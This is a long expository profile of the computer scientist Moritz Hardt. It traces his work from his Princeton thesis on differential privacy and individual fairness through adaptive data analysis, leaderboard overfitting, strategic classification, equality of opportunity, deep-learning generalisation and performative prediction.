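# Moritz Hardt: career and work, from Princeton theory to a Max Planck directorship

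## Who is Moritz Hardt, and how did a thesis on privacy lead him to fairness?

Moritz Hardt is a computer scientist who studies the theory of machine learning and its use in decisions about people. He directs the Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. He trained in theoretical computer science, where researchers prove what algorithms can and cannot do, and his thesis dealt mostly with the privacy of people whose records are in a database.

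Hardt finished his doctorate at Princeton University in November 2011 and went to IBM Research Almaden in California. He says he then worked full-time at Google from 2015 to 2017. After some years at the University of California, Berkeley, he joined the Max Planck institute part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022.

Hardt had a Berkeley appointment by April 2017, when the Max Planck institute announced his talk *Discovering discrimination in supervised learning* (2017) and introduced him as a Google Brain scientist and a Berkeley assistant professor on leave. He was teaching there by the autumn, when he gave the course *CS 294* (2017) on fairness in machine learning. The institute still called him an assistant professor in its 2021 press release, *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*, but his own page and the institute's current profile, *Moritz Hardt*,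 give his Berkeley title as associate professor. Berkeley probably hired him at the lower rank and promoted him, and the press office used an old title.

Much of his work concerns classifiers, which are programs that use data to assign a label, such as "will repay", to a person or item. A model learns from data called the training set, and researchers score it on separate data called the test set.

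### The doctorate

Hardt's advisor at Princeton was the theorist Boaz Barak. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *A Study of Privacy and Fairness in Sensitive Data Analysis* (2011), Hardt thanks Barak for teaching him not to draw artificial borders around research areas. He also thanks three mentors. Steven Rudich believed in him before he started graduate school, and their long conversations about complexity theory shaped his view of the field. Kunal Talwar introduced him to differential privacy during an internship at Microsoft Research, and Hardt calls their collaboration the starting point of the thesis. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, let him take part in "developing a new notion", almost certainly the definition of fairness in the last chapter.

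Hardt worked on privacy before fairness. He and Talwar had written a paper on privacy by November 2009, with a footnote about Hardt's visit to Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory. Dwork introduced him to fairness during an internship in 2010, according to the acknowledgments of the fairness textbook he later wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan.

The thesis begins with organisations that published data they thought harmless. The US National Institutes of Health released aggregate counts of gene variants among patients in disease studies, without names. Homer and colleagues then showed that anyone who had a person's DNA could tell from the counts whether that person was among the patients, and therefore had the disease. The agency closed public access to the counts. Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 anonymous subscribers, and Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov re-identified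 users by matching their ratings with public reviews on IMDB. In both cases, the attackers used outside information that the publishers had not planned for.

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output of an analysis. It assumes very little about what an attacker already knows. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for every two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

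$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D') \in S].$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. If a published statistic had a 20% chance of coming out above some threshold without a certain patient's record, its chance with her record is between about 18.1% and 22.1%, because the bound applies in both directions. The protection is weaker for groups, and ten people's records together can change the probability by a factor of up to $e$, about 2.7. The definition also doesn't guarantee that nobody will learn anything about the patient from the data, and Dwork had proved that no useful analysis could.

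### Privacy as geometry

The guarantee requires adding noise to the answers. Suppose an analyst asks $k$ counting questions, such as how many people in the database smoke and have lung cancer. One person's data can change each answer by at most one, so the answers can change by up to $k$ in total. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds independent random noise of typical size $k/\varepsilon$ to every answer. With 100 questions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each count is typically off by about 1,000.

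Hardt and Talwar (2009), in *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy*, worked out how much of that noise is unavoidable. Roughly speaking, for $k$ questions they reduced the error per question from order $k$ to order $\sqrt{k}$, a factor of ten for 100 questions if one ignores constants and logarithms. The analyst must submit all the questions at once, and there cannot be more of them than the database has entries. If $k$ is below the logarithm of the number of possible types of person, there is nothing to gain, because the Laplace mechanism is already optimal in the worst case.

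Hardt and Talwar's "K-norm mechanism" treats the $k$ answers as a point in $k$-dimensional space. The shifts that one person's data could cause fill a convex body $K$, whose shape depends on the questions. Laplace noise isn't fitted to that shape. The K-norm mechanism draws a random point from $K$, stretches it by a random factor and adds the result to the true answers, so the noise is large only in directions in which one person's data could have moved them.

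They used a packing argument to show that no private method could do much better. If $K$ has a large volume, a scaled-up copy of it has room for about $e^k$ points that all lie far from one another. Each point is the correct set of answers for some database at most $k/2\varepsilon$ records away from the empty one. On each of these databases, a very accurate private method would have to give answers near the correct point at least half the time. Changing one record can lower that probability by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so on the empty database the same method would have to give answers near every one of the points with probability at least $e^{-k/2}/2$ each. But there are $e^k$ points and their neighbourhoods do not overlap, so the probabilities would add up to more than one, which is impossible. This was the first result to separate differential privacy from its popular weaker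 version, which allows a small extra probability $\delta$ of failure.

A gap remained between the limit and the mechanism's error, because the limit depends on the volume of $K$, while the error depends on how far a typical point of $K$ lies from the centre. For random questions, known theorems about random polytopes close the gap. For arbitrary questions, Hardt and Talwar had to assume the hyperplane conjecture, which goes back to Jean Bourgain in 1986. It states that any convex body of volume one, in any number of dimensions, has a flat slice whose volume stays above a fixed constant. If the conjecture holds, a recursive version of their mechanism comes within a factor of order $\log^{3/2} k$ of the best possible error.

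Later work removed the assumption in two ways. Bhaskara and colleagues avoided relying on the conjecture in 2012 and also improved the approximation factor, according to a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Differential Privacy* (2012). Klartag and Lehec (2024) then supplied the last step in a proof of the conjecture in *Affirmative Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound*, so the original argument no longer depends on an unproved assumption. The survey *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) credits the result to them and to Bizeul.

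The thesis's other main privacy result, with Guy Rothblum, handles far more questions than there are people in the database, even when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers (a situation Hardt returned to in his later work on adaptive data analysis). Their multiplicative weights mechanism keeps a rough public guess at the database's contents. When a question arrives, the mechanism compares the guess's answer with a noisy version of the true answer. If the two are close, the analyst gets the guess's answer, with almost no loss of privacy. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the noisy answer, and the mechanism corrects the guess by raising or lowering the weight of each type of person in it. The guess can be badly wrong only a limited number of times before these corrections make it a good one, so the total privacy loss stays bounded however many questions the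 analyst asks.

For $n$ people and $k$ questions, the error is of order $\sqrt{n \log k}$. With a million of each, and ignoring constants, a count would be off by about 3,700. The Laplace mechanism would add noise larger than the database. Even without privacy protection, an error of this order arises when the million people are a random sample of a larger population. The drawback is running time, which grows in proportion to the number of possible types of person. That number can be enormous when each record has many attributes. Hardt spends much of the rest of the thesis looking for ways to avoid this.

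### "Fairness Through Awareness"

The last chapter, which takes up 28 of the thesis's 186 pages, is about a harm that privacy does not cover. It is joint work with Dwork, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from a *Wall Street Journal* article of August 2010 about the credit card company Capital One. An advertising network sorted visitors to the company's website into 66 groups, one of them named "White Picket Fences", and Capital One used the group to decide which card to show. The worry is "steering", the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit, which can happen even if nobody's data leaks.

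The authors reject the obvious remedy of deleting the protected attribute, say race, from the data. First, other data often encode the attribute redundantly. One informal study predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own entry would hide very little. Second, not knowing the attribute can itself lead to bad decisions. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the most talented in the majority go into finance. A firm that is unaware of this difference and looks for talent only among finance students will pick the wrong members of the minority.

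They also reject statistical parity, the rule that the people accepted should have the same demographics as the population. A hostile lender could satisfy it by accepting the least qualified members of a minority, then cite their defaults to justify refusing the whole group later.

What they put in its place is individual fairness, the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand be treated similarly. To state this exactly they assume a metric, a function $d(x,y)$ that gives the distance between any two people for the task. The classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability for each outcome, and it must satisfy a Lipschitz condition:

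$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the simplest version both distances run from 0 to 1, and for a yes-or-no decision $D$ is just the difference between the two chances of a yes.

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for a loan and the metric puts them 0.05 apart. If the bank approves Ana with probability 0.70, it must approve Ben with a probability between 0.65 and 0.75. A cut-off that accepts Ana for certain and rejects Ben for certain breaks the rule, since their chances differ by 1, so the bank has to randomise near the cut-off. An awkward result is that Ana and Ben can have identical chances and still get different decisions.

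The bank may pursue any goal as long as it meets the fairness condition. It states its costs, and a linear program, a standard and efficient kind of optimisation, finds the fair classifier with the lowest expected cost. A solution always exists, because giving everybody the same chances satisfies the condition.

Individual fairness generalises differential privacy by applying the same inequality to any choice of objects and distances. In the privacy case, the two applicants become two databases, the distance between them is $\varepsilon$ times the number of records in which they differ, and $D$ is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of any one output. For databases that differ in one record, the Lipschitz condition is then exactly the definition of $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. The exponential mechanism, a standard privacy tool, also gives a fair classifier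 with small loss when the metric has a simple enough structure, and the proof that some loss is unavoidable reuses the packing idea from the paper with Talwar.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz condition guarantees near-parity between two groups only when the metric places them close together on average. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members, but only 10% of everyone else, fall in a low-credit cluster. The condition allows a bank to show that cluster a worse offer. A hostile bank could show it an insulting one, driving away 90% of the minority but only 10% of its other customers. For such cases the paper offers a modified procedure, "fair affirmative action", which enforces parity and relaxes the similarity requirement between the groups.

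All of this depends on a metric, and an obvious objection is that nobody supplies one. "Fairness Through Awareness" calls this one of the most challenging aspects of its framework. It replies that institutions already use metrics, in credit scores and college admissions for instance, but usually keep them hidden, and that it would be better to publish and debate them. A regulator might impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation might propose one. Hardt adds in his thesis that machine learning could help estimate distances within a group, while comparisons across groups may need human judgement.

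The reply is a good argument for openness, but it does less to show that a suitable metric exists. Hardt concedes in a footnote to his thesis that a credit score ranks people by quality. That is not obviously the same as measuring how alike they are. Disputes about discrimination are also mostly about comparisons across groups, which are left to human judgement. The mathematics guarantees fairness relative to the chosen metric, even if that metric is prejudiced. Hardt's later criterion, equality of opportunity, does not need a metric.

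In a 2021 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt said he "got into social issues through my work on differential privacy" and had realised that privacy was only one of many questions his discipline had ignored. "Computer science had neglected society," he said. The thesis fits that account, although its acknowledgments suggest that Dwork's invitation mattered as much as any realisation. His complaint seems justified for fairness in classification, since he and his co-authors knew of no other work on the topic in 2011, whereas his department's page *Algorithmic Fairness* now mentions thousands of papers. But it is too sweeping for computer science as a whole, because the privacy researchers who took him in as an intern were already working on medical records and census tables.

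## What did he work on at IBM and Google?

Hardt was a postdoc and then a research staff member at IBM Research Almaden. From 2015 he was at Google, where he belonged to the Foundations of Applied Machine Learning group, according to a profile by NCWIT, an American organisation that promotes women in computing. He also lists a 20% consulting agreement with Google from 2017 to 2019, after his full-time job there.

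At IBM he helped find a use for differential privacy that had nothing to do with keeping secrets.

### Asking the same data many questions

Suppose an analyst has a random sample of $n$ people and wants the average of some quantity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in the whole population. She takes the average in her sample. If she chose the question before seeing the data, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that she is off by more than $\tau$ to

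$$2e^{-2\tau^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 people and $\tau = 0.05$, that chance is about 4 in $10^{22}$. She could fix a billion billion questions in advance and have less than one chance in a thousand of getting any of them wrong by more than 0.05.

Analysts rarely work like that. They look at the data, notice something and ask a follow-up question. The bound doesn't cover this practice, called adaptive data analysis, in which each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which Hardt wrote with Dwork, Feldman, Pitassi, Reingold and Aaron Roth, gives an example of how badly things can go. Suppose an analyst has data on 1,000 people with 1,000 attributes each, all pure noise with a population average of zero. She checks whether each attribute's sample average is above or below zero, then builds an index that adds the attributes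 with positive averages and subtracts the rest. The index's population average is zero, but its average in her sample is about 0.8 standard deviations, some 25 times the usual sampling error, because the index adds up a thousand small chance deviations in that sample.

The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for every new question, but collecting it is usually expensive, and splitting one dataset into many portions leaves little data for each question.

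Dwork and her co-authors instead keep the analyst away from the raw data and answer her through a differentially private algorithm, which adds noise. Anything she computes from private answers is itself private, so her choice of the next question, however she makes it, barely depends on any one person's record. By Bayes' rule, for a dataset $S$ and a question $q$,

$$\frac{P[S \mid q]}{P[S]} = \frac{P[q \mid S]}{P[q]}.$$

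Privacy stops the right-hand side from growing large for most datasets, so the left-hand side can't grow large either. One can therefore infer very little about her sample from the question she asked. It is almost as if she had drawn the sample after choosing the question, when the ordinary guarantee holds. In the example with the index, the chance effects she collected were only about 0.03 in size, and noise several times larger would have made most of her signs random.

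How many questions a sample then supports depends on how much computing one allows. A fast method adds independent noise to each answer. For $m$ adaptive questions it needs a sample of order

$$n \approx \frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\log m)^{3/2}}{\tau^{5/2}},$$

so $m$ can grow roughly as $n^2$. The multiplicative weights mechanism from Hardt's thesis supports a number of questions nearly exponential in $n$, but it is slow. Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and then Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved that this gap is real. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get much beyond $n^2$ questions.

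These results describe how the number of adaptive questions a sample can support grows with its size, and the guarantees are weaker for small samples. With the unspecified constants set to one and $\tau = 0.1$, a sample of 10,000 supports about 30 adaptive questions with the fast method, which is no better than splitting the data. With a million records, the noise method supports about 12,000 questions, compared with about 1,400 for splitting. Bassily and colleagues tightened the bounds in 2015.

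The paper appeared in 2015 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC gave it a 10-year Test of Time Award in Prague in June 2025, which Hardt shares with his five co-authors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (2025), the award recognises "the work that founded the area of adaptive data analysis". That description seems fair, because although statisticians had long dealt with special cases, such as choosing variables and then running a regression on them, Dwork and colleagues knew of no earlier general treatment.

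### The Ladder

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, faces the same problem. Entrants submit predicted labels for a test set, see their score on a public leaderboard and submit again. Kaggle computes the public scores on one part of the test set and keeps the rest for the final ranking, and the public scores are often too good.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on such a leaderboard that needs no machine learning. The attacker submits random yes-or-no labels many times, keeps the submissions that scored better than half, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions scored on 4,000 labels produce a final entry that appears about 61% accurate but does no better than chance on any other data.

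Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is $\eta$, an entrant can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, so she learns little about the hidden labels however often she submits. After $k$ submissions scored on $n$ labels, the leaderboard's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Under the attack, the error of Kaggle's method is at least of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with $k$. The Ladder avoids Hardt and Ullman's hardness result because it tracks only the best score so far instead of scoring every submission accurately.

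Kaggle gave Blum and Hardt the submissions from a competition on predicting photo quality, and they re-scored all 1,785 valid ones with the Ladder. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. So the Ladder seems not to harm an honest competition. But little overfitting had occurred in this one, so the test is weak evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting among real entrants.

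A follow-up paper, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), concluded that "something like Ladder is inevitable". It also found that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Blum and Hardt had anticipated this with a more conservative version of the Ladder, which runs one copy for each rank instead of each team.

They also suggested why overfitting is sometimes mild in practice. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect running the Ladder. Hardt returned to this question in his later book on benchmarks.

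### People who game the classifier

Applicants for a school place or a loan can adapt to a classifier too. Pupils do better when their parents own many books, so a school might use the number of books at home to choose whom to admit. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal. Hardt's other co-authors were Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters, who had been his intern in 2014.

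They model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his features, at a cost that both players know. He gains 1 if Jury accepts him and loses 1 if not, so he will change his features whenever he can turn a rejection into an acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features.

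Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to any family. If the school announces a cut-off of 100, every family with more than 50 books will buy any it lacks. If it announces 150, only families that started with more than 100 will find that worthwhile, and the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

The solution works in general for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the value of the end state minus that of the starting state. Hardt and his co-authors give an efficient algorithm for these costs that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier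 closely is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness to local optima, classifiers that no small change would improve. It also treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, the theory Hardt later developed at Berkeley.

The model doesn't count families' expenses against the school, even though a family with 110 books now has to buy 40 more to get a place its child already deserved. It also assumes every change is gaming, so it treats a family that buys the books and reads them as no better qualified than before.

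### Equality of opportunity

Hardt co-founded the Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) when fairness was still a small subject in computer science. He and Barocas held the first one in December 2014 at the machine learning conference NIPS in Montreal. A separate conference, now called ACM FAccT, grew out of the workshops in 2018. Lawyers and social scientists attend it as well as computer scientists.

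His own next step was a criterion that relies on recorded outcomes instead of a similarity metric. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use only three things: the decision $\hat{Y}$, the true outcome $Y$ and the protected attribute $A$. Equality of opportunity requires that qualified members of each group be accepted at the same rate:

$$P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1] = P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1].$$

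Suppose a bank approves 80 of 100 creditworthy applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another. The bank violates the criterion because these rates differ, regardless of how it treats applicants who would default. If it already gives everyone a credit score, it can equalize the rates without retraining anything by lowering the cut-off for the second group, raising it for the first, or doing both. A simple search finds the common rate that costs the bank least.

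Unlike statistical parity, the criterion never rules out a perfect classifier. It also stops a hostile lender from filling a quota with the least qualified members of a minority, because it counts only qualified applicants. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. To meet it, the bank may have to decide some borderline cases at random.

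Hardt and his co-authors tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a lender profits from a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them do not default, which matches the common cut-off score of 620. Among applicants who would not default, black applicants were much less likely to qualify under that single cut-off than white or Asian applicants. The table shows the lender's profit under each rule as a share of its maximum profit with no constraint.

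| Rule | What is equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | The cut-off score | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | Approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | Approval rate in the whole group | 69.8% |

Equality of opportunity therefore cost the lender less than a quarter of what statistical parity did. These figures are illustrative and don't predict a real bank's losses. Hardt and his co-authors used default on any account because it shows the differences between the rules more clearly. The corresponding default rate on individual new loans was only about 2%.

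They also argue that the criterion gives lenders the right incentive. If a score predicts poorly for a small group, a lender that only maximises profit may turn away the group's good borrowers along with the bad. Equality of opportunity requires the lender to approve those good borrowers at the same rate as in other groups and bear the cost of the defaults that come with them. The lender can reduce that cost by collecting better data, which the applicants can't do.

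The paper also describes the criterion's limits. Hardt and colleagues construct an example with two lenders. One lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with the language they speak at home, which acts as a stand-in for race. The other's uses only income, which differs by race but directly determines the chance of repayment. Both scores have exactly the same statistical relation to race and repayment, so any test that uses only those statistics must pass both or fail both, although many people would call the first score profiling and the second reasonable. They conclude that a violation of the criterion is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove unfairness, and that meeting it doesn't prove fairness either, since the recorded outcomes may be biased. They also recommend adjusting cut-offs only when better features and more data aren't available.

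The repair requires the lender to know each applicant's race and apply different cut-offs by race, but American credit law generally forbids lenders to consider race. The criterion is easier to use for auditing a lender than for setting its cut-offs.

### Networks that learn random labels

Hardt's other main subject at Google was generalisation, or why a model that does well on its training set also does well on new data. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) gave an answer that resembles the privacy work in *Train faster, generalize better*. They proved that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, produces nearly the same model if one swaps a single training example, provided it doesn't run for too many steps. A model that depends so little on any one example has similar errors on the training set and on new data.

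A year later Hardt helped to show that this couldn't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck", and there was no relation between images and labels to learn. They then trained standard image networks on the relabelled images without changing any settings. Chiyuan Zhang, the first author, was an intern at Google at the time.

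A small version of Google's Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set. On the test set it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but it scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

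The result matters because the usual theories explained generalisation by limits on what a model can fit. If a family of models is too simple to fit noise, a good fit to the training data means the model has learned a real pattern. These networks can fit noise, so the theories give no useful bound for them. The stability theory fails for a different reason, which is that its strict form of stability doesn't depend on the labels. Its bound on the gap would therefore have to be equally small for true and random labels, but the experiment shows that the gaps differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about the earlier paper by Hardt, Recht and Singer.

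Another candidate was regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Switching these off lowered test accuracy on ImageNet from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so regularisation can't be the main reason the networks generalise. It didn't reliably prevent memorisation either, although one network, AlexNet, failed to fit the random labels when the researchers used a technique called weight decay.

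The paper won a best paper award in 2017 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Devansh Arpit and colleagues replied that year that being able to memorise is different from doing so, and found that networks trained on real data learn simple patterns first. In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson went further, arguing that the puzzle isn't special to deep learning and that a different kind of existing theory can explain it. In the original paper, a simple linear method that fitted every training label exactly had an error rate of only 1.2% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which lends some support to his first point.

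Neither reply saves the explanation that the experiment challenged. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks could in effect choose only among simple rules, they would have made many errors on the random training labels, but they made almost none.

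## What did he do at Berkeley?

At Berkeley, Hardt and his students began to study what happens after an institution acts on a prediction. Equality of opportunity applies to a lender's decisions and doesn't account for what happens to borrowers afterwards, although a loan that ends in default can leave someone worse off than a refusal.

### Loans that lower credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) examines whether fairness rules help the groups they are supposed to protect. Hardt wrote the paper with Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf and Max Simchowitz, and the students in his 2017 fairness course commented on an early presentation of it.

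In their model, a bank sees each applicant's credit score $x$, which determines the chance $\rho(x)$ that the applicant would repay. A borrower's score rises by $c_+$ after repayment and changes by a negative amount $c_-$ after default, so the expected change from a loan is

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

In the paper's example, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank expects to make money only on applicants whose chance of repayment is above 80%. A bank that maximises profit therefore lends only to people whose scores should rise.

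A fairness rule can lead a bank to make more loans that lower borrowers' expected credit scores. Suppose 60% of the majority and 20% of a minority have a 90% chance of repaying, and everyone else has a 50% chance. With no rule, the bank lends only to the safer applicants, and the minority's average score rises by 10.5 points. Statistical parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. If the minority is a tenth of the population, the bank then earns most by lending to 60% of each group, so it lends to an additional 40% of the minority, all with a 50% chance of repaying. Each of those loans lowers the borrower's expected score by 37.5 points, and the minority's average score falls by 4.5 points overall.

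Equality of opportunity would lower the average score even more here. Most of the minority's good borrowers are among the people with a 50% chance, so the bank would have to lend to nearly half of the minority on top of the safe 20%, and the average would fall by about 7.7 points. Liu and her co-authors prove that either rule can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the scores are distributed. Equality of opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

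They also ran the model on the credit scores from the equality of opportunity paper. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, statistical parity lowered the average score of black applicants, while equality of opportunity had about the same effect as no rule. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the average. The paper shows that fairness rules can backfire, but it isn't a general argument against them. If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it already lends that group too little, so the rules are more likely to help.

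The good record of the profit-maximising bank depends on the assumption that the bank loses money on any loan that would hurt the borrower. A lender that earns high fees from struggling customers would not fit this assumption. The model also covers only one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless. Instead of either rule, Liu and her co-authors suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, while limiting how much profit the bank loses. That requires a good forecast of how loans affect people, which is harder to get than a credit score.

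The machine learning conference ICML (2018) gave the paper one of its two best paper awards.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes or data it is meant to predict. A bank that thinks an applicant is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a traffic app reports that a road is clear, drivers take that road and it fills up.

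Economists had long worried about this. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tell this history and say that machine learning had ignored it.

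Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into the theory of learning. The paper is by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner (who now leads a group in Tübingen) and Hardt. Standard theory assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and his co-authors replace it with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys the model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $Z$, its true cost is the "performative risk",

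$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The parameters appear twice, because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the data.

In practice, companies deal with shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data and fit the next model to them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

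If this process settles, it ends at a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models when each is judged on the data it would produce.

Suppose a bank sets interest rates based on the default rate it predicts, and the actual default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. The bank predicts 10% and sees 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. The predictions approach 20%, which is stable because a prediction of 20% produces a default rate of 20%. But if the bank predicted no defaults, only 10% of borrowers would default. That prediction would be wrong, but it would be optimal because it has the lowest average squared error, 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point.

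Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower the performative risk. "Learning" means fitting the current data better, and "steering" means moving people to a state where the model makes smaller errors. The bank that predicts zero fits the current data worse but gains more from steering.

### When retraining works

The main theorem says when retraining reaches a stable point. It uses three quantities:

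- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data change.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

Suppose two models differ by a distance $d$. Their data then differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the best models for the two sets of data are at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$ apart. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable point $\theta_{PS}$, and after $k$ rounds

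$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

In the bank example, the sensitivity is 0.5, because raising the prediction by one point raises the default rate by half a point. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the ratio is 0.5 and the bound halves at each retraining. The bank starts 10 percentage points from the stable prediction, so the bound is 5 points after one retraining, 2.5 after two and about 0.01 after ten. In this simple case, the actual distance shrinks exactly as fast as the bound.

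If the ratio is 1 or more, or if the loss isn't both smooth and strongly convex, retraining never settles in some cases. A stable point may not exist when people react abruptly. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives it at least a 50% chance of a jam, and otherwise crowd onto it, every retrained forecast will be wrong.

The theorem also covers strategic classification, where applicants game a classifier, and gave the first guarantee that plain retraining can work in that setting. The paper's experiments combined real credit records with an assumed rule for how applicants react, so they don't show how strongly real predictions shape outcomes.

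### Stable but bad

A stable model can still be a very poor one. Perdomo and his co-authors had proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this distance can be too large to mean anything. All three were Hardt's students. They constructed a problem with performative risk

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \left(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta\right)\|\theta\|^2$$

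and a single stable point at $\theta = 0$. Once the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, the bracket is negative and every other model does better than the stable one. Retraining still converges as long as the ratio is below 1. Between 0.5 and 1, then, it reliably finds the worst model available.

They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who never hears anything that challenges his views. Data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it, even if another model would do much better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner adopted the comparison in their survey.

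Miller and his co-authors proposed minimising the performative risk directly. If the ratio is below 0.5 and the population's reactions meet a further condition, the risk is bowl-shaped, and standard search methods can find its lowest point. It is faster to estimate how people react to different models and then choose the best model according to that estimate, but this depends on the estimate being good.

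In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) strengthened the objection. He answered Morgenstern by proving that an algorithm can always find predictions that match the outcomes they cause, even when people react abruptly, if it may randomise. But he also gave an example in which such predictions pass every test of calibration, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk.

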